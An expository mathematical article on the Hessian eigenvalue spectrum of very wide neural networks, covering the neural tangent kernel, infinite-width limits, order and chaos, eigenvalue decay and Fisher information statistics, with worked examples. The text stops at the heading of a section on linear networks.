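# The Hessian spectrum of very wide neural networks, and how tight the asymptotic results are

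## The Hessian, its two parts and the limits in which width grows

A neural network is a function with adjustable parameters. Training adjusts them to lower the loss, a number that measures how badly the network's outputs fit a set of examples. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the parameters. For a network with P parameters, it is a P × P matrix, and the entry in row j and column k is the rate at which the slope of the loss along parameter j changes as parameter k changes. Networks in ordinary use have millions of parameters or more, so the full matrix is far too large to write down. Most questions about the Hessian concern its eigenvalues, which together make up its spectrum. For networks with very wide layers, meaning layers with very many units, mathematicians can calculate parts of the spectrum and bound others.

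### Curvature and the learning rate

The Hessian H is symmetric, so it has P mutually perpendicular eigenvectors v, each satisfying Hv = λv for some number λ, its eigenvalue. Moving a distance s along a unit eigenvector v changes the loss by the slope in that direction times s, plus ½λs², up to third-order terms. Along v, the loss therefore curves steeply upwards if λ is large and positive, barely curves if λ is near zero, and curves downwards if λ is negative. The largest eigenvalue is called the sharpness.

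Sharpness matters in practice because it limits the learning rate. Each step of gradient descent subtracts the gradient times the learning rate η from the parameters. If the loss is exactly quadratic and has a minimum, each step multiplies the distance to the minimum along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ by 1 − ηλ. The distance shrinks only if this factor lies between −1 and 1, which requires η < 2/λ. The same η applies to every direction, so the largest eigenvalue determines the upper limit. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, work through a case with eigenvalues 20 and 1, where the limit is 0.1. At η = 0.09, the factor along the direction with eigenvalue 20 is −0.8, and the iterates zigzag towards the minimum. At η = 0.11, it is −1.2, and they zigzag away from it, even though they still converge along the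 direction with eigenvalue 1. Momentum, which adds a fraction μ of the previous step to the current one, raises the limit to 2(1 + μ)/λ.

The ceiling works differently for networks because their losses are not quadratic. Cohen and colleagues trained networks on the full data at every step and found that the sharpness tends to rise until it reaches 2/η, then hovers at or just above that value while the loss continues to fall unevenly. *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026) starts from the observation that large-scale training often crosses the boundary without becoming unstable. The 2/λ ceiling is proved only for quadratics, but in a network it still marks the point where oscillation begins along the direction of greatest curvature, because the loss near any given point is approximately a quadratic whose matrix is the local Hessian.

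### Two parts from the chain rule

Write fᵢ for the network's output on example i, ℓ for the loss on one example as a function of that output, and N for the number of examples. The training loss is the average

ℒ = (1/N) Σᵢ ℓ(fᵢ).

The parameters θ enter only through the outputs, so one derivative gives

∂ℒ/∂θⱼ = (1/N) Σᵢ ℓ′(fᵢ) ∂fᵢ/∂θⱼ.

Both factors on the right depend on θ. Differentiating again with the product rule gives two sums:

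Hⱼₖ = (1/N) Σᵢ ℓ″(fᵢ) (∂fᵢ/∂θⱼ)(∂fᵢ/∂θₖ) + (1/N) Σᵢ ℓ′(fᵢ) ∂²fᵢ/∂θⱼ∂θₖ.

The sum with ℓ″ is the Gauss–Newton part G, and the sum with ℓ′ is the residual part R, so H = G + R. With C outputs per example, ℓ″ becomes a C × C matrix and R gains a sum over outputs. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2019) write the same split as I + S in *The Asymptotic Spectrum of the Hessian of DNN Throughout Training*.

A network with two parameters in series illustrates both parts. Let f = ab, let the target be 0, and let the loss be ½f². At a = b = 1 the gradient of f is (1, 1), so G = [[1,1],[1,1]], with eigenvalues 2 and 0. The only nonzero second derivative of f is the mixed one, so R = [[0,1],[1,0]], with eigenvalues 1 and −1. Their sum H = [[1,2],[2,1]] has eigenvalues 3 and −1. If the target is 1 instead, the fit is exact, so ℓ′ and R are zero and H = G.

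The usual losses are convex in the output, so ℓ″ and the eigenvalues of G are never negative, and all negative curvature comes from R. R shrinks as the errors on individual examples shrink, which is why many analyses of trained networks keep G and drop R. For squared loss, G also equals the Fisher information matrix if the network's output is taken as the mean of a Gaussian. This matrix is the average outer product of the gradients of the log-likelihood. Karakida, Akaho and Amari (2018) study G as the Fisher information matrix in *Universal Statistics of Fisher Information in Deep Neural Networks*.

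### The tangent kernel

Stack the gradients of all outputs on all examples as the rows of a matrix J, which has NC rows and P columns. For squared loss, G = JᵀJ/N, a P × P matrix. The product in the other order, JJᵀ, is only NC × NC. Its entries are inner products between the parameter gradients of two outputs:

Θ(x, x′) = Σⱼ (∂f(x)/∂θⱼ)(∂f(x′)/∂θⱼ).

This function of two inputs is the neural tangent kernel (NTK), and JJᵀ is its Gram matrix on the training set.

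The two products share their non-zero eigenvalues. Suppose JJᵀu = λu with λ ≠ 0. Multiply both sides by Jᵀ and regroup: JᵀJ(Jᵀu) = λ(Jᵀu). The vector Jᵀu cannot be zero, since then λu would be zero too, so Jᵀu is an eigenvector of JᵀJ with the same λ. The argument runs backwards in the same way. As a worked case, take

J = [[1,1,0],[1,0,1]],

which belongs to a model with outputs θ₁ + θ₂ on one example and θ₁ + θ₃ on another. Then JJᵀ = [[2,1],[1,2]], with eigenvalues 3 and 1. The larger product JᵀJ = [[2,1,1],[1,1,0],[1,0,1]] has eigenvalues 3, 1 and 0. The extra zero belongs to the direction (1, −1, −1): raise θ₁ and lower the other two by the same amount, and neither output moves.

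Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*, describe the duality as one between a sample-by-sample matrix and a feature-by-feature one. Its practical value is a matter of size. For a network with a million parameters and a hundred examples, a 100 × 100 matrix holds every non-zero eigenvalue of G. Other losses only add weights. If D is the block-diagonal matrix of the second derivatives ℓ″, then G = JᵀDJ/N has the non-zero eigenvalues of D^½ JJᵀ D^½/N. For the cross-entropy loss with two classes the weight is 1/(2 + eᶠ + e⁻ᶠ), which is at most 1/4, at the decision boundary, and tends to zero for examples that the network classifies with confidence. (Jacot and colleagues print a 1 where the 2 should be.)

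The same eigenvalues also determine how fast the network learns. Under gradient descent with very small steps on the squared loss, the vector of errors r obeys dr/dt = −JJᵀr/N. An error pattern along an eigenvector of JJᵀ with eigenvalue λ therefore decays at the rate λ/N, so the network learns the steep directions of the loss surface first.

### Two parametrisations

How large the eigenvalues are depends on a convention. Consider a network with one hidden layer of n units, input dimension d and activation function σ:

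f(x) = (1/√n) Σₘ aₘ σ(wₘ·x/√d),

where every weight starts as an independent random number of variance one. This is the NTK parametrisation. The standard parametrisation leaves out the prefactors and starts from smaller weights instead, with variance 1/n in the output layer and 1/d in the first. At the start of training the two describe the same random functions. But a unit step in a standard output weight equals √n unit steps in its NTK counterpart, so first derivatives are √n times larger and second derivatives n times larger. A top eigenvalue of order one in the NTK parametrisation becomes one of order n in the standard parametrisation, and the ceiling 2/λ on the learning rate shrinks like 1/n instead of settling at a constant. A claim that sharpness grows with width means little until its author names the parametrisation. Jacot and colleagues use the NTK version, Karakida and colleagues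 the standard one.

The one-hidden-layer network also shows why large width makes anything calculable. Differentiating with respect to the aₘ and the wₘ gives a tangent kernel with two terms:

Θ(x, x′) = (1/n) Σₘ σ(uₘ)σ(uₘ′) + (x·x′/d)(1/n) Σₘ aₘ² σ′(uₘ)σ′(uₘ′),

where uₘ = wₘ·x/√d and uₘ′ is the same quantity for x′. Each term contains an average over n independent units. As n grows, the law of large numbers removes the randomness, and the kernel at any fixed pair of inputs approaches a definite number, which for deeper networks follows from a recursion over the layers.

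### Three ways of growing

That argument holds for a fixed pair of inputs. The behavior of a whole spectrum depends on how the number of examples scales with the width, and the literature covers three cases.

In the fixed-data limit, n goes to infinity while N stays fixed. The Gram matrix keeps its size and converges entry by entry, so its eigenvalues converge too. Jacot and colleagues work in this limit but simplify it by sending the layer widths to infinity one after another. Their experiments use layers of equal width and still agree closely with the formulas. Training in this limit is lazy, meaning that the parameters barely move and the kernel stays constant. As Lavie and colleagues note, real networks often train far from this regime, and their kernels change substantially, which is called feature learning. Feature learning returns at infinite width under a different scaling, which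 divides the output by √n and multiplies the learning rate by n.

The proportional limit sends width, input dimension and number of examples to infinity together at fixed ratios. Fan and Wang (2020), in *Spectra of the Conjugate Kernel and Neural Tangent Kernel*, derive limiting spectra for it at random initialisation. In this limit the Gram matrix grows as fast as its entries converge, so small errors in the entries add up and noticeably change the spectrum. In their example with a purely linear activation, the Gram matrix of the last hidden layer's features (the conjugate kernel, the σσ term of Θ above) converges to the Gram matrix of the inputs when the data are fixed, but in the proportional limit random-matrix noise remains however wide the network is.

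In the proportional limit, the number of parameters is of order n² and still grows faster than the number of data points, N. Benigni and Paquette (2025), in *Eigenvalue distribution of the Neural Tangent Kernel in the quadratic scaling*, let N grow in proportion to the number of parameters, with N/(dn) and n/d fixed. This is the threshold at which a network has just enough parameters to fit its data exactly. In the proportional limit, the σ′σ′ term of the kernel tends to a multiple of the identity matrix and only shifts the spectrum. When N grows like dn, this term has a non-trivial distribution and supplies the whole bulk, while the σσ term has rank of order only √N. Pennington and Bahri (2017), in *Geometry of Neural Network Loss Surfaces via Random Matrix Theory*, had earlier made the ratio of parameters to data points central to a model of the full Hessian.

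A one-hidden-layer network with n = d = 1,000 has about a million parameters. With 100 training examples it is near the fixed-data limit, with 1,000 it is in the proportional limit, and with a million it is at the interpolation threshold. With 10,000, it is less obvious which limit to use. Any finite network can be scaled up toward any of the three limits, so only a comparison with its actual spectrum can show which one approximates it best.

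### The pattern to explain

Before theorists studied these limits, experiments had already shown a pattern in the Hessian's eigenvalues. Sagun, Bottou and LeCun (2016), in *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning*, computed exact Hessians for networks small enough to allow it. Some of these networks classified 1,000 handwritten digits from the MNIST collection. After training, nearly all eigenvalues lay in a sharp peak around zero, called the bulk, and a few positive ones, called the outliers, lay well away from it. They then studied networks with 18, 74, 162, 282 and 434 parameters on data from two Gaussian clouds in the plane, centred at (1, 1) and (−1, −1). Two eigenvalues stood apart from the rest, and larger networks only added more eigenvalues near zero. Widening the clouds until they overlapped increased the top two eigenvalues by more than random initialisation could explain.

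In *Empirical Analysis of the Hessian of Over-Parametrized Neural Networks*, Sagun, Evci and colleagues (2017) trained networks with 10, 30, 50 and 70 hidden units on the same 1,000 digits, with the same step size and number of iterations, and plotted the 120 largest eigenvalues of each. The four curves had the same shape at the upper end, and all four networks still had small negative eigenvalues, orders of magnitude smaller than the outliers. This is modest evidence about width, since 70 units is narrow. It also concerns the end of training, when a shared step size can itself limit the top eigenvalue, so it doesn't test how that eigenvalue grows with n at random initialisation. The number of outliers is even less certain. On data with several clusters it roughly tracked the number of classes, but for one network trained on 20 clusters the largest gap in the spectrum gave 2 outliers, the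 largest ratio gave 3, and a threshold at the bend of the curve gave 21.

Sagun and colleagues offered an explanation for part of the bulk. When the network has a single output, G is a sum of N rank-one matrices, so at least P − N of its eigenvalues are exactly zero. With C outputs, the count becomes P − NC. This argument is correct but does not explain all the cases observed. The 2016 MNIST network with 10 hidden units has 7,960 parameters, while NC is 10,000, so the bound guarantees no zeros, but the measured Hessian was already highly singular. Arjevani (2026), in *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning*, which deliberately reuses the older title, adds that the bulk persists when examples far outnumber parameters, and even for the expected loss over infinitely many examples. Arjevani also objects to explanations based on random matrices, because the same pattern appears in very small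 networks, where no limit applies. Other groups have found bulk and outliers in many architectures and in related matrices, including the tangent kernel's Gram matrix.

### Four kinds of result, and what tight means for each

Theorems about wide networks differ in what they promise, and the word "tight" changes its meaning accordingly.

Jacot and colleagues prove that for every k, the trace of Hᵏ, which is the sum of the k-th powers of the eigenvalues, approaches an explicit expression as the widths grow. Because this limit is exact, its tightness depends only on how large the error is at finite width n and how fast it falls as n grows. Fan and Wang prove that averages over the spectrum converge, but warn that this does not determine where the largest and smallest eigenvalues lie. One eigenvalue among N has a weight of only 1/N in an average, so it can lie far outside the limiting distribution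 without contradicting the theorem. But the largest eigenvalues dominate an unnormalised sum of high powers, so such a sum does determine them.

An order of growth gives the power of n but may leave the constant open. In the standard parametrisation, Karakida and colleagues find that the mean eigenvalue of the Fisher matrix falls like 1/n while the largest grows like n. They also derive the constants, under an independence assumption. Such a result is tight if the upper and lower bounds have the same power of n. Their bounds are not tight for networks whose number of outputs grows with the width. The largest eigenvalue is then at least of order n and at most of order n², and at n = 1,000 these bounds differ by a factor of about a thousand.

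Upper bounds with constants hold at finite size and give a number. *Wolkowicz-Styan Upper Bound on the Hessian Eigenspectrum for Cross-Entropy Loss* (2026) gives one for three-layer networks with smooth activations, where no closed form for the largest eigenvalue exists. By the Wolkowicz-Styan inequality, the largest of P eigenvalues is at most m + s√(P − 1), where m is their mean and s is their standard deviation. For the 3 × 3 matrix JᵀJ above, with eigenvalues 3, 1 and 0, this gives 3.10 against a true value of 3. For a matrix with 5,000 eigenvalues equal to 1 and 5,000 equal to −1, it gives about 100 against a true value of 1. The inequality is sharp when the spectrum has one dominant outlier and very loose when the weight is spread over many eigenvalues of similar size. A bound can also have the right power of n but a constant that is wrong by orders of magnitude, so the power and the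 constant need separate checks.

Finally, some results are laws that many models share. Karakida and colleagues call their formulas universal because the same formulas apply across many depths and activation functions, though the constants differ from network to network. *Universal characteristics of deep neural network loss surfaces from random matrix theory* (2022) uses the word in the stronger sense of random-matrix theory, where the same statistical behaviour appears whatever the details of the matrix. A shared law is tight if it agrees with measured spectra to within sampling noise. But if very different matrices all obey the law, a network's agreement with it does little to confirm the particular model used to derive it.

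## The large eigenvalues as the spectrum of the tangent kernel

The non-zero eigenvalues of the Gauss–Newton part G are those of the tangent kernel's Gram matrix on the training set, weighted by the curvature of the loss and divided by N. As the network's width grows, this Gram matrix converges to a deterministic matrix whose entries are given by a recursion over the layers. The large eigenvalues of G can then be calculated from the data, the activation function and the depth, without sampling any weights. They are also the large eigenvalues of H, because the spectral norm of the residual part tends to zero in the same limit.

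### The recursion

Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, derived the limiting kernel for fully connected networks, where every unit takes input from every unit in the layer before. They use the NTK parametrisation and multiply each bias by a constant β, which controls how much the biases matter. The sum that enters a unit, before the activation function σ acts on it, has many independent terms, so in the limit it is Gaussian. Let Kₗ(x, x′) be the covariance of that sum at two inputs x and x′ in layer l, over random initialisations. It starts from

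K₁(x, x′) = x·x′/d + β².

Each further layer needs two averages over a Gaussian pair (u, u′) whose variances and covariance are the values of Kₗ:

Kₗ₊₁(x, x′) = E[σ(u)σ(u′)] + β²,

K̇ₗ₊₁(x, x′) = E[σ′(u)σ′(u′)].

The tangent kernel starts at Θ₁ = K₁ and then follows

Θₗ₊₁(x, x′) = Θₗ(x, x′) K̇ₗ₊₁(x, x′) + Kₗ₊₁(x, x′).

The final term comes from the newest layer of weights and the product from all the layers below it. A network with L layers of weights has the kernel Θ_L. If it has C outputs, their kernels are identical and the cross terms between outputs vanish, so every eigenvalue of the Gram matrix appears C times.

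### Two inputs in a ReLU network

The ReLU activation leaves positive numbers unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. For a pair (u, u′) with common variance q and correlation cos φ, both averages have a closed form:

E[σ(u)σ(u′)] = (q/2π)(sin φ + (π − φ) cos φ),

E[σ′(u)σ′(u′)] = (π − φ)/2π.

Take one hidden layer, no biases, and two inputs of squared length d at an angle of 60°. Then K₁ is 1 for each input with itself and 1/2 between the two. The formulas give K₂(x, x) = 1/2 and K₂(x, x′) = 0.304, with slope averages of 1/2 and 1/3. So

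Θ₂(x, x) = 1 × 1/2 + 1/2 = 1,

Θ₂(x, x′) = 1/2 × 1/3 + 0.304 = 0.471.

The Gram matrix [[1, 0.471],[0.471, 1]] has eigenvalues 1.471 and 0.529. For squared loss with N = 2, the non-zero eigenvalues of G are half of these, 0.736 and 0.264, and the maximum learning rate is 2/0.736, or about 2.7. Adding a second hidden layer changes the diagonal entries to 0.75 and the off-diagonal entries to 0.338, so the eigenvalues of G become 0.544 and 0.206.

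A finite network's values vary around these. With one hidden layer of n units, Θ₂(x, x) is an average of n independent terms, each with mean 1 and variance 3, so its standard deviation is √(3/n). That is 0.17 at 100 units and 0.017 at 10,000.

### The limit theorem for G

Jacot and colleagues turned the kernel limit into a statement about the Hessian in their 2019 paper. Let Θ̃ be the limiting Gram matrix and D, as before, the matrix of second derivatives ℓ″. In the fixed-data limit, for every power k,

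Tr(Gᵏ) → Tr((DΘ̃/N)ᵏ).

For a single output, the right-hand side is a sum over all closed walks of k steps among the training examples. Each step from example i to example j multiplies the walk's term by ℓ″(fᵢ)Θ(xᵢ, xⱼ)/N. The convergence holds at initialisation and uniformly over any finite period of training.

The proof uses the fact that G shares its non-zero eigenvalues with DJJᵀ/N, so the traces of their powers agree, and that the entries of JJᵀ converge to those of Θ̃. In the two-input example, Tr(G) is 1 and Tr(G²) is 0.611. The fourth root of Tr(G⁴) is 0.739, close to the top eigenvalue of 0.736.

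With N fixed, G has at most NC non-zero eigenvalues regardless of the network's width, and the traces of its first NC powers determine all of them. Every eigenvalue of G therefore converges, including the largest.

### Which networks the conditions exclude

The theorem covers fully connected networks whose activation function has four bounded derivatives, such as tanh, softplus or GELU. It doesn't cover ReLU and leaky ReLU, which have a kink at zero, or convolutional networks and transformers. For G alone, the smoothness condition is stronger than the argument needs. Jacot and colleagues proved in 2018 that the kernel converges at initialisation for any Lipschitz activation, meaning one whose slope is bounded. ReLU is Lipschitz, so the two-line proof above gives the spectrum of G for a ReLU network at initialisation. Their proof that the kernel stays constant during training assumes a bounded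 second derivative, but they add in a footnote that the smoothness assumptions do not seem strictly necessary.

The theorem also sends the layers to infinity one after another, which would make each layer much wider than the next, but the authors expect the result to extend to layers that grow together. Fixed N is the more serious restriction in practice. A network with 1,000 units per layer, trained on all 60,000 MNIST training digits, has far more examples than units per layer, and the theorem doesn't specify how wide the network would have to be for the result to apply.

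The theorem requires the loss to have a bounded gradient wherever the loss is bounded, a mild condition that squared loss and cross-entropy both satisfy. It also assumes that training follows continuous gradient descent, the idealised version with infinitely small steps, so it does not cover the large steps at which Cohen and colleagues saw sharpness hover near 2/η.

### The check at width 5,000

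Jacot and colleagues tested the formulas on networks with two hidden layers of 5,000 units each, trained with squared error on 256 MNIST digits shrunk to 14 × 14 pixels. They tracked Tr(H), Tr(H²), Tr(H³) and Tr(H⁴) through training, averaged over 250 trials, once with a smoothed ReLU and once with a version shifted and rescaled to have mean zero and variance one. The averages lay on the predicted curves. Only Tr(H) and Tr(H²) changed visibly early in training, when the residual part contributes to them.

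Such a network has about 26 million parameters, so a small kernel matrix correctly predicted four numbers about a matrix with 26 million rows. But this is an easy case for the theory, because the width is about twenty times the number of examples. Averaging over 250 trials also hides how much a single network varies around the mean. The fourth trace depends almost entirely on the largest eigenvalues, so its agreement with the prediction supports the theory for the outliers much more than for smaller eigenvalues. The comparison also uses only one width, so it doesn't measure how fast the error shrinks as the width grows.

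### Steep directions as principal components

Principal component analysis finds the directions in which data points spread out most. Kernel principal component analysis does the same after replacing each input with a feature vector, and it needs only the inner products between those vectors. Here the feature vector of an input is the gradient of the network's output at that input with respect to the parameters, and the inner products are the entries of Θ̃. The eigenvectors of Θ̃ are therefore the kernel principal components of the training data, without the usual subtraction of the mean.

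Each component corresponds to a direction in parameter space. If u is a unit eigenvector of Θ̃ with eigenvalue λ, that direction is the unit vector v = Jᵀu/√λ, and a small step s along v changes the training outputs by s√λ u. In the two-input example, moving along the steeper direction raises both outputs, while moving along the shallower direction raises one output and lowers the other. Jacot and colleagues describe the loss near a minimum as a narrow valley, with the large components as its cliffs and the small ones as its floor.

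Pixel values in raw images are never negative, so no two images lie more than 90° apart, and every entry of the ReLU kernel is positive. A matrix with only positive entries has a top eigenvector whose components all share one sign. Moving the parameters along the direction of greatest curvature therefore raises the output on every image or lowers it on every image, whatever the labels are.

*How the Hessian-Spectrum of Neural Networks Depends on Data* (2026) uses the same duality to estimate the ten largest Hessian eigenvalues of two-layer networks on MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR10. Its bounds assume that there are at least as many examples as input dimensions and that the feature matrix has full rank, which the paper describes as strong and unrealistic.

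### A fixed spectrum for squared loss, a moving one for cross-entropy

For squared loss, ℓ″ is 1 at every output and the kernel is constant in the limit, so the spectrum of G does not change during training. Jacot and colleagues report that a separate proof extends the kernel's constancy to unlimited training time for this loss. The large eigenvalues of a finite network trained on squared loss can therefore change only to the extent that the network departs from the limit.

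With cross-entropy, the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of G can change even in the limit, where the kernel is fixed, because the weight on each example depends on the network's outputs. For two classes, this weight is p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability of one class. For the same two inputs as before, the eigenvalues of G are 0.184 and 0.066 when both outputs are zero. They fall to 0.033 and 0.012 when both outputs reach a size of 3, at which point the network is about 95% sure of each. If only one output has reached that size and the other is still zero, the eigenvalues are 0.131 and 0.017, and the top eigenvector leans heavily towards the example whose output is zero.

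The restriction to finite training time matters. In *Divergence of Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel in Classification Problems*, Yu, Tian and Chen (2025) prove that under cross-entropy the kernel of a finite ReLU network does not stay near its limit forever. At some time and some pair of inputs, it differs from the limit by at least λ₀/(2N²), where λ₀ is the smallest eigenvalue of Θ̃. This bound does not shrink with width. They argue by contradiction. If the kernel stayed close to its limit, its smallest eigenvalue would stay above a positive constant and the loss would fall to zero. But cross-entropy approaches zero only as the outputs go to infinity, which forces the weights and then the kernel to diverge.

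Yu and colleagues trained a network with three hidden layers of 2,000 units for 10,000 epochs on six points with alternating labels around a circle, and the outputs kept growing at all six points. They say the kernel also appears to go to infinity, but they have not proved it.

The result rules out a single width that suffices for all training times. This is consistent with the theorem for G, which fixes the training time first and then lets the width grow. The result also weakens the prediction for G less than the prediction for the kernel. Multiplying every weight in a bias-free ReLU network with L layers by c multiplies the output by cᴸ and the kernel by c²ᴸ⁻², so under this kind of growth the kernel rises only as a power of the output. The factor p(1 − p) falls exponentially as the output grows, so its product with the kernel still tends to zero.

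### Order and chaos

How unequal the eigenvalues are depends on what the layers do to the differences between inputs. Suppose the activation function is scaled so that E[σ(z)²] = 1 for a standard Gaussian z, and the weights and biases are scaled by √(1 − β²) and β, so that the variance stays at 1 in every layer. Jacot, Ged and colleagues (2019), in *Order and Chaos*, show that a single number then controls very deep networks:

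r = (1 − β²) E[σ′(z)²].

If two inputs have correlation 1 − ε in one layer, with ε small, their correlation in the next is about 1 − rε. In the ordered phase, r is below 1 and all inputs become alike with depth. In the chaotic phase, r is above 1 and even nearby inputs move apart. The diagonal of the kernel obeys Θₗ₊₁(x, x) = rΘₗ(x, x) + 1, so it converges to 1/(1 − r) in the ordered phase and grows like rᴸ in the chaotic phase. The off-diagonal entries approach the diagonal value in the ordered phase and stay bounded in the chaotic phase, where they become small relative to the diagonal.

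The eigenvalues follow from these two shapes. An N × N matrix whose entries all equal c has one eigenvalue Nc, for the pattern that is constant across examples, and N − 1 zeros. A multiple of the identity has N equal eigenvalues. Xiao, Pennington and Schoenholz (2019), in *Disentangling Trainability and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, worked out the corrections at large but finite depth. With variance 1 and a single output, their results for smooth activations such as tanh are:

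| Eigenvalues of Θ̃ | Ordered, r < 1 | Critical, r = 1 | Chaotic, r > 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest | about N/(1 − r) | about (N + 2)L/3 | of order rᴸ |
| The rest | of order L rᴸ | about 2L/3 | of order rᴸ |
| Largest divided by a typical other | grows exponentially with depth | tends to (N + 2)/2 | tends to 1 |

On the critical line the ratio for ReLU is (N + 3)/3 instead. With 256 examples, the top eigenvalue is about 86 times the others for ReLU and 129 times for tanh. Xiao and colleagues computed exact infinite-width kernels for 12 and 20 inputs and found the predicted ratios. They also trained ten-layer networks, which stopped learning once the learning rate passed a fixed multiple of 1/λ, where λ is the predicted top eigenvalue.

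With C outputs, an ordered network has C dominant eigenvalues, one for a constant shift of each output. Jacot and colleagues point out that this agrees with measured spectra, in which the number of outliers is often close to the number of classes. The matching count is suggestive but can't establish the cause. An ordered kernel would produce C outliers even for inputs with no class structure, whereas the outliers that Sagun and colleagues measured changed with how much the clusters overlapped. The eigenvectors might distinguish outliers caused by the ordered kernel from those caused by class structure.

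ReLU networks with biases are formally in the ordered phase, since r = 1 − β² is below 1. The proven bound on the distance from a constant kernel shrinks like r to the power L/2. At β = 0.1, r is 0.99, so the bound takes about 138 layers to halve, and at ordinary depths the network behaves much more like a critical one. Subtracting the mean of the activation function and rescaling it raises r to 1.45 for ReLU at the same β, which takes the network out of the ordered phase. *Order and Chaos* shows that layer normalisation after the activation has the same effect in the limit, while layer normalisation before it has none. In plots of the loss around a minimum, for networks with three hidden layers of 1,000 units, the valley is narrow with a smoothed ReLU and much rounder with the normalised version.

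A flat spectrum makes training fast but hurts generalization. If the kernel between different inputs is close to zero, fitting the training examples has almost no effect on the prediction for a new one. Xiao and colleagues trained convolutional networks on 1,000 images from CIFAR-10. Deep in the chaotic phase, every configuration fitted the training set perfectly but scored around 10% on test images, which is chance for ten classes. The infinite-width kernel also describes finite networks less accurately there. *Analyzing Finite Neural Networks* (2020) finds that the kernel changes substantially during training in the chaotic phase, and more so with depth, so the theory holds only when depth is small compared with width, whereas in the ordered phase it holds at any depth.

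### The small eigenvalues of the kernel

Below the top few, the eigenvalues of the ReLU kernel fall off as a power law. *Explicit loss asymptotics in the gradient descent training of neural networks* (Velikanov and Yarotsky, 2021) assumes infinite width and a data set large enough to treat as a smooth density in d dimensions. The j-th eigenvalue of Θ̃/N is then close to Λj^(−ν), with ν = 1 + 1/d.

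The exponent comes from a kink in the kernel. In the closed form above, Θ₂ is about 1 − φ/2π for small angles, so it drops linearly with the distance between two inputs in every direction, which creates a kink where they coincide. The Fourier transform of a function with such a kink decays like the frequency to the power −(d + 1). The number of independent waves with frequency below F grows like Fᵈ, so the j-th wave has a frequency of order j^(1/d), and its eigenvalue is of order j^(−(d+1)/d). Adding layers preserves the kink and hence the exponent. Velikanov and Yarotsky also derive the constant Λ explicitly for one hidden layer, but leave it open for deeper networks.

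Other proofs reach the same exponent under different assumptions. *Characterizing the Spectrum of the NTK via a Power Series Expansion* (2022) obtains it for two-layer ReLU networks with biases. *On the Eigenvalue Decay Rates of a Class of Neural-Network Related Kernel* (2023) studies the decay for multilayer ReLU networks on general domains and input distributions. *On Generalization in Bilevel Least Squares with Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2026) proves upper and lower bounds with the same power of j for inputs in a ball, so the power is tight. The constants in these two bounds are unspecified.

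Smoother activations give faster eigenvalue decay. Velikanov and Yarotsky replace ReLU by its q-th power and find ν = 1 + (2q − 1)/d, except at half-integer q, where this kink disappears. The 2022 power-series paper also finds faster decay for tanh than for ReLU. The full 2019 theorem requires smooth activations, so it excludes ReLU, the activation that gives the power law with exponent 1 + 1/d. At initialisation, however, the result for G needs only the weaker Lipschitz condition, which ReLU satisfies.

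At a minimum with zero loss, these are the eigenvalues of the Hessian, apart from exact zeros. In three dimensions ν is 4/3, so if the law held from the first eigenvalue onwards, the thousandth would be 10,000 times smaller than the first. This decay produces near-zero eigenvalues in addition to the P − NC exact zeros. It may help to explain why Sagun and colleagues found a highly singular Hessian in a network with fewer parameters than outputs on its training set, though that network had only ten hidden units and was far from infinitely wide. It also fits Arjevani's observation that the bulk remains with unlimited data, since the eigenvalues of the limiting kernel accumulate at zero however many examples there are.

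High-dimensional data are harder to match to the formula. In numerical kernels with d between 1 and 10 and up to 10,000 examples, the spectrum took longer to reach its asymptotic form as d grew. On MNIST, Velikanov and Yarotsky measured a clear power law with exponent 1.35. The formula gives 1.001 for d = 784, the number of pixels, and would give 1.35 only if d were about 3. They attribute the mismatch to the digits filling only a thin, lower-dimensional part of pixel space, and their theory does not predict the exponent in that case.

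## Fisher information statistics shared by many architectures

The limiting kernel depends on every pair of training inputs, so its eigenvalues usually have to be computed numerically. They reduce to a short formula if the inputs are independent high-dimensional Gaussian vectors, because such vectors have nearly the same length and are nearly perpendicular. Karakida and colleagues used this simplification to calculate the mean, second moment and maximum of the eigenvalues of the Fisher information matrix, which equals G for squared loss. Their networks are fully connected, have random weights and use the standard parametrisation.

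### Two constants for each network

Let layer l have αₗn units, where the αₗ are fixed ratios. Each weight has variance w divided by the width of the layer below, and each bias has variance v. Two overlaps describe how a pair of inputs x and x′ passes through the network. The forward overlap Aₗ is the product of a unit's outputs on x and x′, averaged over the units of layer l. The backward overlap Bₗ is the sum of δ(x)δ(x′) over the same units, where δ is the derivative of the network's output with respect to a unit's pre-activation.

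The forward overlap starts at A₀ = 1 if x and x′ are the same input and at A₀ = 0 if they are different. It then follows

Aₗ = E[σ(u)σ(u′)],

where u and u′ are Gaussian with variances and covariance given by wAₗ₋₁ + v. The backward overlap starts at B_L = 1 and runs down through the layers:

Bₗ = w Bₗ₊₁ E[σ′(u)σ′(u′)].

These are the same Gaussian averages as in the tangent-kernel recursion, kept separate for each layer.

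The derivative of the output with respect to a weight is the output of the unit below times the δ of the unit above. Multiplying these derivatives for x and x′ and summing over all weights into layer l gives αₗ₋₁n Aₗ₋₁Bₗ. Summing over layers gives an entry of the Gram matrix JJᵀ, which Karakida and colleagues write as ακn with

κ = (1/α) Σₗ αₗ₋₁ Aₗ₋₁Bₗ.

Here l runs from 1 to L, and αn² is the number of parameters to leading order. The constant is κ₁ when x and x′ are the same input and κ₂ when they are different. For each output, the Gram matrix therefore has ακ₁n on the diagonal and ακ₂n elsewhere.

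The eigenvectors of such a matrix are the pattern that is constant across examples and all patterns that sum to zero. After division by N, G has

- C eigenvalues equal to α((N − 1)κ₂/N + κ₁/N)n,
- C(N − 1) eigenvalues equal to α(κ₁ − κ₂)n/N,
- and zeros for the rest.

The mean eigenvalue is Cκ₁/n, and the mean squared eigenvalue is Cα((N − 1)κ₂²/N + κ₁²/N), which does not depend on n.

The activation function, the depth and the variances affect the formulas only through κ₁, κ₂ and α, which is why the formulas are called universal. The argument requires κ₂ to be positive, which is true if the network has biases or if the activation function has a non-zero average over a standard Gaussian, as ReLU and the sigmoid do. A tanh network without biases has κ₂ = 0, so terms that the calculation neglects affect its largest eigenvalues.

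### A linear network worked through

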